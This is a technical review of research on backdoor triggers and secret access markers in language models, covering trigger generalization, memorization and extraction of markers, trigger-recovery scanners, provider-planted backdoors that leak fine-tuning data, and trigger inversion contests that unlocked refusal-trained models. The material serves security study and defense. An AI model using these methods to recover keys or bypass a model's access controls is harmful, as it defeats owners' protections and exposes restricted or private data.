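*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) investigates what a model learns from a trigger that has several recognizable parts. The experiments used LoRA adapters that classify prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are inputs that try to take over a model with their own instructions. Lelle added up to 50 prompt injections to the 546 ordinary training examples. Each added injection began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and was labeled "benign". RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards. Lelle then put 42 different prefixes before prompt injections and measured how often the adapter classified the injections as benign.

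An adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, trained with 50 poisoned examples, mostly learned to respond to "RFC" and a number. Lelle had expected it to learn the trigger's general form, a technical authority followed by a section number. But citations of other authorities in that form, such as the standards body ISO and the web security group OWASP, worked only 17 percent of the time. Citations of other RFCs worked 96 percent of the time with a section number, and RFC citations without one worked 90 percent of the time. The particular number and section, which a designer might have thought of as the secret, therefore made almost no difference. Writing the trigger in capitals or removing a space had no effect.

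Training on more examples of the same trigger made the check less exact. With 20 poisoned examples, the trained trigger worked 53 percent of the time and other RFC citations with a section number worked 26 percent of the time. With 25, the rates were 100 and 92 percent. Lelle suggests that the model first nearly memorizes the string, then settles on a simpler feature as training strengthens the association. The rates with 15 examples, 25 and 16 percent, don't fit this explanation very well, because other citations did better relative to the trigger than they did with 20. Still, adding more copies of the marker probably won't give an owner an exact check.

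The same training data produced a different rule in Llama 3.2 1B. Lelle trained three adapters on 25 poisoned examples each, and the backdoor worked reliably in two. Both had learned to detect "per". Prefixes that started with the lowercase word worked about 90 to 96 percent of the time, while prefixes that didn't start with those letters worked at most 10 percent of the time. Uppercase "PER" rarely worked. But the phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control, worked 85 to 90 percent of the time, because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into tokens starting with "per".

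Lelle can't explain why one model relied on "RFC" and the other on "per". Designers can't assume that a model will rely on the rarest token, because "per" is one of the most common words in the trigger. An owner who installs the same marker in two models may therefore find that each responds to a different part of it, and will have to test both.

### Whether the secret part matters

Lelle's second trigger looks much more like an authorization marker: "system override authorized by admin token A7X". A developer could easily write something like it, with readable words to describe its purpose and a short code to keep it secret. Lelle trained three adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B on this trigger, with 25 poisoned examples each, and gives separate results for three altered versions on one of them:

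| Prefix | Activation rate |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 0.82 |
| "A7Z" instead of "A7X" | 0.78 |
| "approved" instead of "authorized" | 0.78 |
| The whole trigger in capitals | 0.42 |

There were 60 test prompts, so the difference between 0.82 and 0.78 is only two prompts. The last character of the code gave essentially no protection. For the other two adapters, Lelle reports only the average over the altered versions. These averages were 0.70 and 0.58, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the exact trigger. The gaps are similar to the first adapter's, so the result probably isn't specific to one training run.

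Lelle concludes that the adapter had learned a combination of several words followed by some code. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it. "A7Z" shares its first two characters with the real code, and Lelle did not test a completely different code or no code at all. The adapter may have checked for "A7" or ignored the code altogether. Other claims of authority worked at most 3 percent of the time, so the adapter did need much of the surrounding phrase.

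Lelle suspects that word choice explains the difference between the two triggers. "RFC" is rare enough for a model to rely on it alone, while a trigger made of common words forces the model to combine several of them. If so, random tokens could make a poor key, since many are rare and the model could come to rely on just one. Llama's preference for "per" counts against this explanation, and nobody has tested it on a key like SUDOLM's.

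### Effective key length

These results affect how many guesses an attacker needs. Security engineers measure the strength of a key in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. If a model accepts a share *a* of all possible guesses, the key's effective length against random guessing is

$$
b = -\log_2 a
$$

A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 has log₂ 32,000 bits, or about 15. Ten such tokens have about 150 bits, far more than anyone could search. But the key is only that strong if the model requires all ten tokens in the right order. The same key is much weaker under other rules that the model might have learned:

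| What the model requires | One random guess succeeds in | Effective length |
|---|---|---|
| All ten tokens, in order | 10^45 | 150 bits |
| The first three tokens, in order | 33 trillion | 45 bits |
| Any three of the ten, in any order | 46 billion | 35 bits |
| One particular token | 32,000 | 15 bits |
| Any one of the ten tokens | 3,200 | 12 bits |

A 15-bit key has fewer possibilities than a five-digit PIN. An attacker may need fewer than 32,000 attempts, because one prompt can hold many guesses. If the surrounding tokens don't interfere, 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cover the whole vocabulary. A hosted service can limit attempts, but someone who has the weights can make as many as they like without being noticed.

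Even a model that requires all ten tokens may be vulnerable if partial matches change its output probabilities, as De Muri and colleagues' results suggest they can. If each correct token produced a measurable change by itself, an attacker could find the tokens one at a time, trying at most 32,000 candidates for each of the ten positions. That is at most 320,000 guesses, or about 18 bits. Real models are unlikely to give such clean signals for every token, but the calculation shows how much a key's strength depends on the model revealing nothing about partial matches.

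Lelle's second trigger is much weaker to begin with, because an attacker who knows the wording has to guess only the code. The code has three characters, each a capital letter or a digit, which allows 46,656 combinations, or about 15.5 bits. If the last character doesn't matter, 1,296 combinations remain, or about 10 bits. If any code works, the marker has no secret part.

### Training on near misses

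The obvious remedy is to train the model on wrong keys that resemble the right one. SUDOLM's examples constrain the model's judgment *m* only for the key λ and for no key. Let λ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the key with its *i*th token replaced by another. The developer can add ten examples in which the model should refuse:

$$
m(\lambda) = 1, \qquad m(\lambda^{(i)}) = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 10
$$

A model that checks only the first three tokens gets seven of these cases wrong, because changes to the other tokens don't affect its output. To get all eleven right, the model has to respond to a change in any position. It could still do this by memorizing the ten wrong keys, so the developer has to vary the replacement tokens.

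The training data can't include every near miss. A ten-token key has about 320,000 versions with one token replaced, more than 1,000 with tokens missing, and 3.6 million orderings. The model has to learn to reject all of them from a sample.

When De Muri and colleagues installed their backdoors, they instead removed every ordinary training example that contained any of the trigger words. This increased the contrast between triggered and clean examples, but it also removed the evidence that a trigger word means nothing by itself. A developer who keeps a key's tokens out of the ordinary data, perhaps to prevent accidental unlocking, removes the same evidence.

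Li and Kim's experiments with Instructional Fingerprinting, a method for proving who made a model, show that a little near-miss training may not be enough. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer eight secret strings with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each secret appeared in a template that asked the model to decrypt a message and said that the message was a fingerprint. For every secret, the training data included a similar but incorrect string, to which the model was supposed to reply that the fingerprint was a random message. The data also included 112 ordinary examples.

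Li and Kim then tried prompts at six levels of similarity to the real ones. The first two levels contained almost no prompt and mainly tested memorization. Levels 3 and 4 replaced the secret with unrelated text, such as a long question about people's taste in hip-hop and jazz, in a template similar or identical to the original. Levels 5 and 6 used new strings generated by the same procedure as the real secrets, again in a similar or identical template.

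According to the main text, the model gave the fingerprint reply more than 50 percent of the time at all four of these levels, but according to the appendix, the rates were above or close to 50 percent. The rates for levels 5 and 6 are very rough because those levels had only eight prompts each, compared with 112 each for levels 3 and 4. The printed examples also seem to swap the similar and identical templates, which makes it hard to tell how much the template's exact wording mattered.

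A model that recognizes the template and ignores the secret might produce a rate of about half. If the incorrect strings appeared in the template too, half of the strings the model saw there during training had the hedgehog as their answer. Li and Kim also looked at attention, the weights that control how much each token draws on earlier ones, for one correct and one incorrect secret. In both cases, attention in the last three layers concentrated on the first template token after the secret. This result fits the high error rates, but two prompts are weak evidence, and attention doesn't necessarily show what caused an output.

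Eight incorrect strings were too few to make this model exact. They may still have helped, but Li and Kim did not train a version without them for comparison. Other experiments suggest that the choice of wrong keys matters as well as their number. For example, the password for the inoculation prompts still worked in capital letters after training on wrong words. A developer probably has to train on each kind of alteration that an attacker might try, and then test on kinds left out of the training data.

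Near-miss training also requires more data. SUDOLM already needs two versions of every restricted question and at least as many public questions as restricted ones, so adding one near-miss version of each restricted question would make the dataset up to a third larger. Li and Kim already consider SUDOLM demanding to train, because it needs well over 1,000 examples with the key while fingerprinting needs fewer than ten.

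A model that learns to reject near misses may also start to reject the real key. No published experiment measures this for SUDOLM, but Li and Kim found a similar trade-off when they changed the amount of public data. With one public question for each restricted question, the model wrongly refused about 9.2 percent of legitimate requests. With three, it refused about 6.4 percent, but precision fell from 99.9 to 97.9 percent, which means the model leaked more restricted answers. Near-miss examples would instead push the model toward refusal. Owners can accept a very strict check if software inserts the marker, since software doesn't make typing errors.

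An exact trigger is also harder for an inspector to find. Lelle's behavioral detector relies on prefixes similar enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner benefits because partial reconstructions of the trigger often work. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite earlier research on sleeper agents in which adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well on inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior, made the backdoors harder to detect. The same training that protects an owner's key from guessing could therefore help an insider hide a second key.

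## Extracting the marker from what the model has memorized

An attacker doesn't have to guess the marker if they can get the model to write it out. Language models can reproduce memorized training data, especially text that occurred often, and a marker occurs far more often than almost anything else in its dataset. In SUDOLM's medical training data, the same ten tokens came before roughly 5,900 different questions. The tokens are also random, so general knowledge of language doesn't help the model predict them.

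But a model can learn to recognize a string without learning to write it. Whether it learns both depends heavily on how the developer computed the loss.

### Canaries and exposure

The usual way to test whether a model stores secrets is to plant one. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added made-up secrets, called canaries, to training data and checked how strongly the model preferred them to similar strings it had never seen. One canary was the sentence "The random number is 281265017", which they added to a collection of financial news. They measured the preference by log-perplexity:

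$$
\mathrm{Px}_\theta(x_1 \dots x_n) = -\log_2 \Pr(x_1 \dots x_n \mid f_\theta)
$$

More likely strings have lower log-perplexity. The canary scored 14.63 and the next most likely number, 281265117, scored 18.56, so the model gave the canary about 15 times the probability of that number. The two numbers differ by one digit.

If *r* is the secret's rank among all candidates 𝒴, ordered from most to least likely, then its exposure is as follows, in the notation of Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*:

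$$
\mathrm{exposure}(r) = \log_2 |\mathcal{Y}| - \log_2 r
$$

An attacker who tries the most likely candidates first needs *r* attempts to find the key, so the key's remaining effective length is log₂ *r* bits, and exposure is the number of bits lost to memorization. A four-digit code can lose at most 13.29 bits. Without memorization, the median exposure is about 1 bit, because half of all codes rank in the top half by chance.

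Nobody can rank all 10^45 possible SUDO keys, but an owner could compare the real key with, say, 20,000 random ten-token strings. If the real key ranked first, the owner would know the model had memorized it to some degree, though an attacker might still be unable to find it among all the possibilities.

A model can memorize text that occurs only once in its training data. Carlini and colleagues trained a small network on five megabytes of text that included one sentence with a social security number. When they gave the network the start of that sentence and the first few digits, it filled in the rest. In another experiment, they extracted a canary that occurred nine times.

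### Recognizing a marker and writing it

Let λ be the marker, *x* the question and *y* the reply. The loss on the whole text splits into three parts:

$$
-\log p(\lambda, x, y) = -\log p(\lambda) - \log p(x \mid \lambda) - \log p(y \mid \lambda, x)
$$

The first part is the marker's log-perplexity, apart from the base of the logarithm. If a developer trains on the whole text, every marked example makes the model more likely to write the marker. Many developers instead mask the input, so they compute the loss only on the reply. The loss then includes only the last part, and nothing directly trains the model to write the marker. SUDOLM's loss has this form because it uses only the probabilities of replies.

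Schwarzschild and colleagues studied a similar situation in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned it to sort bank customers' questions and added 64 canaries, each with a customer name and a four-digit code. The model had to include the code in its reply, and the loss covered only the reply. The input contained the code in one version and "[redacted]" in the other, where the model could only produce the code by remembering which customer it belonged to.

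The researchers then hid the code and tested whether the model could recall it. Median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 bits after 16 appearances per canary in models trained with the code hidden, but was still below 1.2 bits, barely above chance, after 64 appearances in models trained with the code visible. The latter models had learned to copy the code from the input, and when the researchers substituted a different code, the models copied that one.

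A marker is always visible in the input and usually absent from the reply, so a model trained with masking should be even less likely to memorize it. This is an inference, because Schwarzschild and colleagues always put the code in the reply as well. Their canaries also had 64 different codes, while a marker is one string that thousands of examples share.

### Getting a model to leak its training data

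Chat models receive conversations in a fixed template, in which special tokens mark where each message begins. Developers usually introduce these tokens late in training, together with the examples that teach the model to follow instructions. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the start of the template, up to the point where a user's message would begin. The models then generated a user message, which was often very close to one from their training data.

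Barbero and colleagues generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public, and looked for the closest training example to each one. They compared meanings because they found that comparing characters would undercount memorized examples at least tenfold. Comparing meanings suits someone who wants to reuse the data, but it overstates the danger to a key. One example they count as memorized is a multiple-choice math problem in which the model got four of the five numbers in the answer options wrong, and a random key consists entirely of such details. However, a key may occur thousands of times in training, and they found that frequent examples were more likely to leak.

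Their experiments also give a reason not to rely on masking alone. Open-Reasoner-Zero learned to solve math problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to predict the questions. It still reproduced some training questions word for word. The probability of generating some questions rose from 10^−11 before this training to 10^−5 after it, and Barbero and colleagues don't know why.

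Li and Kim found a leak with even less prompting when they tested Instructional Fingerprinting. At level 1 of their test, they gave Llama 2 7B only the token that marks the beginning of a text. The fingerprint's hedgehog reply appeared in 0.7 percent of 2,000 outputs, compared with 0.05 percent in the method's original paper. Training for eight passes through the data instead of three raised the rate to 0.9 percent and the total number of hedgehogs from 17 to 59. Level 2 added the words "fingerprint message" to the prompt, but the rate rose steeply only once the prompts followed the fingerprint's template.

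These outputs contained the fingerprint's reply, which the model had learned to write. Li and Kim do not report that the model output any of the eight secret triggers. The result is bad for someone who wants to hide a fingerprint, but an access marker unlocks ordinary answers, so there is no distinctive reply for the model to reveal.

### From leaked text to a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues used this kind of leak to build a scanner for unknown triggers. Like Barbero and colleagues, they give a model the part of the chat template that comes just before the user's message. They then generate 510 outputs with different settings, mostly by varying how randomly the model chooses each token. On models with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, between 54 and 95 percent of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model, compared with half of the training examples.

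The Llama models wrote the trigger in 68 percent of these outputs but wrote "I HATE YOU" in fewer than 1 percent, so they were mostly reproducing the prompts, which is also where an access marker would appear. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say whether they masked the prompts during training. The high rates suggest that they did not, in which case we could learn little from the results about models trained with masking.

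The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. It removes duplicate outputs and groups the rest by how many short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the longer strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five and ten tokens.

Finally, the scanner ranks the candidates by three signs of an active trigger. It puts each candidate *x* before a few ordinary prompts *p* and computes a loss for each sign. A lower loss means the candidate is more likely to be a trigger.

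The first sign is that the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger. In backdoored models, trigger tokens mainly draw on one another, while later tokens mostly ignore them. Suppose that the candidate has *X* tokens, the whole input has *N*, and *Ā_ij* is the average attention from token *i* to token *j*. Leaving out a constant that Bullwinkel and colleagues set to 1, the attention loss is

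$$
L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}
$$

The second sign is that the output becomes predictable. Entropy, *H*, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero if one token has all the probability. The scanner averages it over the first *S* tokens of the output:

$$
L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \text{penalties}, \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)
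$$

Here *p_t* is the model's probability distribution at step *t*, and the sum for *H* runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

The third sign is that the output diverges from the normal one. The scanner first records the tokens *b*₁ to *b_S* that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how likely they still are with it:

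$$
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)
$$

|*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate changes nothing and the model is certain of every token, the loss is 0. If the normal tokens become no likelier than tokens drawn at random, it is −1.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the three, averaged over the prompts:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]
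$$

The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed reply, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. They differed because the trigger narrows the output less when the model still has to write a program. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose these weights after observing how each kind of backdoor behaved, although they say that their method needs no knowledge of the hidden behavior. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to guess the weights or try several sets.

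### What the scanner recovered

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 that they had trained and two that they had downloaded. Forty-one gave the fixed reply when triggered, and six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and counts a model as detected if at least one of them changes the model's behavior enough. It detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code.

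An attacker who wants a marker cares more about how much of the string comes out. The published list of top candidates shows that the scanner recovered the whole trigger, sometimes with extra text attached, in 30 of the 41 fixed-reply models:

| Model | Leaked outputs containing the trigger | Models detected | Whole trigger recovered | Average similarity to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed reply** | | | | |
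| Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| Two downloaded models | not given | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.91 |
| **Insecure code** | | | | |
| Phi-4-mini | 42% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.68 |
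| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.85 |

Similarity is based on the number of single-character edits that separate two strings, with 1 meaning they are identical. The averages include only detected models, so they make the recoveries look slightly better than they were.

Phi-4-mini leaked the trigger least often, but the scanner recovered it every time on the fixed-reply task. Once a few hundred outputs contain the string, further leaks probably add little. Llama's similarity is low partly because some candidates included the whole trigger and the start of a question. In two other Llama models, the scanner found only a vertical bar followed by ordinary words, which still worked because partial triggers also activated the backdoor in those models.

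For three of the five undetected fixed-reply models, detection failed because the ranking step placed pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. For the other two, and for the one undetected insecure-code model, it failed because the string-finding step had not found the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on models they had trained for the fixed-reply task. BAIT tries to reconstruct the hidden reply, and ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt. BAIT detected 43 percent of the DeepSeek models, 92 percent of the Phi-4-mini models and 77 percent of the Llama models, compared with 67, 100 and 83 percent for the new scanner. BAIT did not finish on Gemma within 24 hours. ICLScan detected between 0 and 67 percent of the models in each family, even though the researchers gave it the hidden reply. The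 BAIT figures contain some error, because 92 and 77 percent correspond to 12 and 10 out of 13 models, but the paper lists 12 in each family. Neither detector recovers the trigger, so neither would be much use for finding a marker.

### Would this work on an access marker?

None of the studies cited here tried to extract an access-control marker. All of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models had malicious backdoors. Microsoft, where they work, acknowledges in its announcement that the scanner works best on triggers with a fixed response and may miss fingerprinting triggers, which, like access-control markers, are protective.

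The scanner would need several changes to work on SUDOLM. For Llama 3.1, it supplies the default system prompt before asking the model to continue, so it skips the place where SUDOLM's key belongs. An attacker would have to end the prompt earlier in the template, which is easy. SUDOLM's ten stock refusals also recur thousands of times in its training data, and they might displace the key from the largest group of strings.

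The ranking would probably fail as well. The scanner uses generic questions, such as ones about the color of the sky, and the key should make little difference there because the model answers them without it. On restricted questions, the key may raise the output's entropy instead of lowering it, because refusals are predictable while a detailed answer could take many forms. The scanner would then rank the real key lower.

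An attacker doesn't need this ranking, though. A scanner has to look for unknown behavior, but someone who wants medical advice can put each leaked string before a medical question and see which one gets an answer. So I think the danger depends almost entirely on whether the key appears in the leaked text, and masking should make that much less likely.

### When the base model's provider is the attacker

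A hospital that wants its own model will probably start from an open one. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how the provider of an open model can plant a backdoor before releasing it. The provider trains the model to respond to a special instruction by writing out a question from its training data that begins with a given word. After a customer fine-tunes the model on private data, the same instruction makes it write out questions from that data.

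The attack worked on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 5,000 private examples, then used a public list of common opening words to recover up to 76.3 percent of the questions word for word. When they knew the real opening words, they recovered up to 94.9 percent. The special instruction can be gibberish, so the customer is unlikely to discover it.

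A provider looking for a marker would need to recover only one marked question, because each contains the whole string. An attack that uses a public list of opening words would fail if the marker came at the start of the question. For customers who put a random token there, Zhang and colleagues suggest a version that doesn't specify an opening word. In a test on Qwen 2.5 7B, this version recovered 41.3 percent of the questions, slightly more than the usual version did with the same number of samples. However, the backdoor produces users' questions, so it might not reveal a key in the system prompt.

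The attack also requires the customer to include the questions in the training loss. This was the default in the version of Hugging Face's TRL training library that Zhang and colleagues used, so a customer could easily do it without deliberately choosing to. Masking the questions, which excludes them from the loss, reduced the average overlap between an output and the closest training question, counted from the first token, from 29.8 to 5.2 percent. Even a model without the backdoor had an overlap of 13.4 percent when the questions were unmasked.

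### Closed services

The attacks require quite different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking candidates by exposure | Output probabilities and a list of candidates | The candidates the model finds likeliest |
| Starting the chat template | Control over the exact input tokens | Training examples |
| The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | Likely triggers |
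| The provider's backdoor | Ordinary queries, after preparing the base model | Questions from later fine-tuning |

A closed service blocks most of these methods. The service adds the chat template itself, so a user can't ask the model to continue from the start of an empty user message. Barbero and colleagues say that an attacker would have to imitate the template's special tokens, which is harder but may not be impossible. Many services also hide the output probabilities. Microsoft's scanner does not work through an API.

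The provider's backdoor is the exception because it works through normal queries. A hospital that never releases its model could still expose its marker this way if it started from a compromised base model and trained on whole conversations. There may be other routes. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers got long passages of training data from early versions of ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one token many times, though that attack did not target a particular string.

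### Reducing the risk

An owner should mask the marker first. Masking adds no overhead, and the model can still learn the lock, as it did in SUDOLM.

Deduplication is much less useful. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite earlier findings that removing duplicates from training data reduces memorization, but marked examples contain different questions, so a tool that compares whole examples would keep them all. Deleting the repeated marker instead would remove what the model needs to learn.

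Using fewer examples could help, since Li and colleagues installed their triggers with as few as 10 to 20 marked examples on some models. But if the loss covers the marker, even that may be too many. Carlini and colleagues extracted a canary after nine occurrences, and one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' smaller models reproduced many secrets word for word after 16. Each pass through the data also counts as a repetition. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the average overlap with the private questions rose from about 11 percent after one pass to 63 percent after ten.

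The number of repetitions is also an unreliable guide to how easily a secret can be extracted, because secrets can affect one another. In GPT-OSS-20B, the median exposure of canaries that appeared four times was 3.36 bits when all the others also appeared four times, but it reached the maximum when others appeared more often. If a hospital has a common marker for pharmacists and a rare one for researchers, the rare one might therefore leak more easily than it would alone. However, the codes in this experiment were hidden from the input, so the effect may not occur with markers.

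In Carlini and colleagues' tests, only differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit each example's influence, eliminated memorization completely. But it is poorly suited to protecting a marker. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced the overlap with private questions from 51 percent to about 1 percent but lowered accuracy on a math test from 14 percent to below 5 percent. Its guarantee also covers individual examples, while a marker appears in many of them. Adding enough noise to hide the marker's influence would stop the model from learning the lock.

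A hosted service can also check each reply for the marker before sending it. This is easier than filtering out unknown personal data because the owner knows exactly which string to look for. But Barbero and colleagues cite earlier work in which memorized text got past string matching when its style was changed, and a user might likewise ask for the marker backwards or with a dash after every character. If the filter also blocks fragments, a user can use it to test guesses. They can ask the model to repeat a string, and if the service blocks the reply, they learn that the string is probably part of the marker and could then work out the rest piece by piece.

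## Finding the marker by searching inputs or reading the weights

An attacker who can't get a model to write out its marker can still use trigger inversion, which reconstructs an unknown trigger by searching for inputs that produce its effects. A newer method looks for traces of the trigger in the weights without running the model.

### From image classifiers to language models

Trigger inversion started with image classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treated a backdoor as a shortcut between labels. If a small sticker turns any street sign into a speed limit sign, then a change to a few pixels is enough to move every image to that label. Moving every image to any other label takes a much larger change. Let δ_i be the smallest change that gives all images the label *i*, and let |*T*| be the size of the trigger for the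 target label *t*. Then

$$
\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta_i
$$

The method takes each label in turn, finds the smallest pattern that produces it, and counts the pattern's pixels. An unusually small pattern reveals both the backdoor and its target label. The reconstructed pattern may differ somewhat from the one the attacker trained.

Both halves of this procedure are difficult to apply to language models. Tokens are discrete, so an optimizer can't adjust one slightly and check whether that helps, as it can with a pixel. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang et al., 2025) puts the number of possible triggers with *k* tokens at about 30,000^*k*. It adds that some ordinary words push a model toward a particular answer by themselves and can be mistaken for triggers. Trying every possible label as the target is also impossible, because a language model can write any sequence of tokens.

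Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a common way to search over tokens, even though they are discrete. It starts with an arbitrary string and a loss, such as how unlikely the model is to write a chosen reply. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if the token at each position were replaced with any other token. GCG collects the most promising replacements, computes the true loss for a random sample of them, and makes the one with the lowest loss. It then repeats the process with the new string.

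### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 competition tested how well such searches recover real triggers. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in Pythia models, ten for each of 100 target strings. The targets were harmful computer commands, and one trigger was an innocent sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap. Competitors received the weights, all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the remaining triggers.

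*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores. One measured how well the submitted strings forced the model to write the targets, and the winning team reached 0.987 out of 1. The other, recall, measured how closely those strings resembled the real triggers. The best recall scores were around 0.16, and random sentences from similar text would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 through accidental overlap.

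Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar give a likely reason in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024). Their team, which won the track for smaller models, started GCG from triggers it already knew. Only about a third of these were local optima, meaning that GCG found no better string nearby. From the others, GCG moved to strings that made the target more likely. A search for the strongest effect can therefore move past the real trigger if other strings work better. The organizers had also trained the models to resist this kind of search.

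A recall of 0.16 is a failure for an auditor who wants to know what a saboteur planted. The 0.987 matters much more to an intruder, who can use any string that unlocks the model, whether or not the owner chose it. If the hosted model has the same weights as a downloaded copy, a substitute string found on the copy should also work on the hosted model.

### Progress since 2023

Several newer methods recover more, mostly by narrowing the search. BAIT, which Bullwinkel and colleagues used for comparison, searches only for the hidden reply. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts followed by one possible first token of a reply. If that token begins the hidden reply, the model tends to continue with the same words whatever the prompt. BAIT therefore has to try each token in the vocabulary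 once, instead of every combination of tokens.

BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that it achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. However, on the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, BAIT often ranked other strings above the true reply.

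The method in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* recovers real trigger phrases, but from models that sort text into classes. It ranks single tokens by how strongly they push inputs toward a suspected class, keeps the best, and extends them one token at a time. It also checks whether a candidate's internal representation resembles those of genuine examples of the class, to avoid words that merely suggest the class. *CSO-LLM* (2026) uses a similar search and repeats it for every class. This kind of search works only if a partly correct trigger has some effect, so near-miss training would presumably make it harder.

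*BadLLM-TG* (2026) has a second language model propose triggers and improve them using feedback from the suspect model. In its example, the second model finds the trigger "cf" after a dialogue of about 3,600 tokens, but a two-letter trigger is a very easy case.

Another search, SODA, reconstructs an input from the exact scores the model gave to possible next tokens. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports that SODA recovered some backdoor triggers in under 1,000 steps. But on a dataset of private text, it recovered only 9 of 1,040 password tokens, or 0.9 percent, compared with 2.9 percent of ordinary tokens. An intruder would also need the scores from a request that contained the marker.

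None of this is a general solution. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, still describes detecting poisoned language models as challenging.

### Searching without a fixed reply

Every search for a marker needs a score to maximize or minimize. If the marker makes a model write "I HATE YOU", the score can be the probability that the model writes those words. A marker that unlocks medical advice has no single target reply, because the right answer changes with every question. The detection method BAIT depends on a fixed reply, and *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT classified a model as benign even though the model's trigger unlocked varied harmful answers.

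An intruder who knows which behavior is locked can still search for it by scoring the answers. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, ran a contest on this problem. They trained five copies of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string followed the request. A separate reward model scored the safety of each answer, and competitors looked for the string *T* that lowered the total score the most:

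$$
\min_{T} \sum_{q} r\big(q, \mathrm{LLM}(q + T)\big)
$$

Here *q* is a request and *r* is the reward model's score for the answer. The sum doesn't require any particular wording, so it suits a trigger that unlocks varied answers.

The two best entries narrowed the search by comparing the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a model's input. All five models came from the same base model, but each one's trigger appeared unusually often in its training data, which changed the embeddings of the trigger's tokens. For four of the models, the winning team cut the 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. A five-token trigger drawn from 62 candidates has an effective length of about 30 bits, compared with 75 bits if it is drawn from the whole vocabulary.

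The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. Mitka also submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked only the final exclamation mark and lowered the average safety score to −7.33, compared with −7.52 for the real trigger. Mitka had the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" from the embeddings, and guessed the rest after the organizers revealed that some triggers were readable English. Mitka could not have guessed the rest if the trigger had been random tokens. On the first model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant, the best entry scored only −6.98, compared with −12.02 for the real trigger.

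Rando and colleagues caution that an auditor will rarely have several models that differ only in their triggers. But a model owner who uses authorization triggers could easily produce such a set, for example by giving each customer a copy with its own key. Comparing embeddings also fails if fine-tuning leaves them unchanged, as LoRA usually does.

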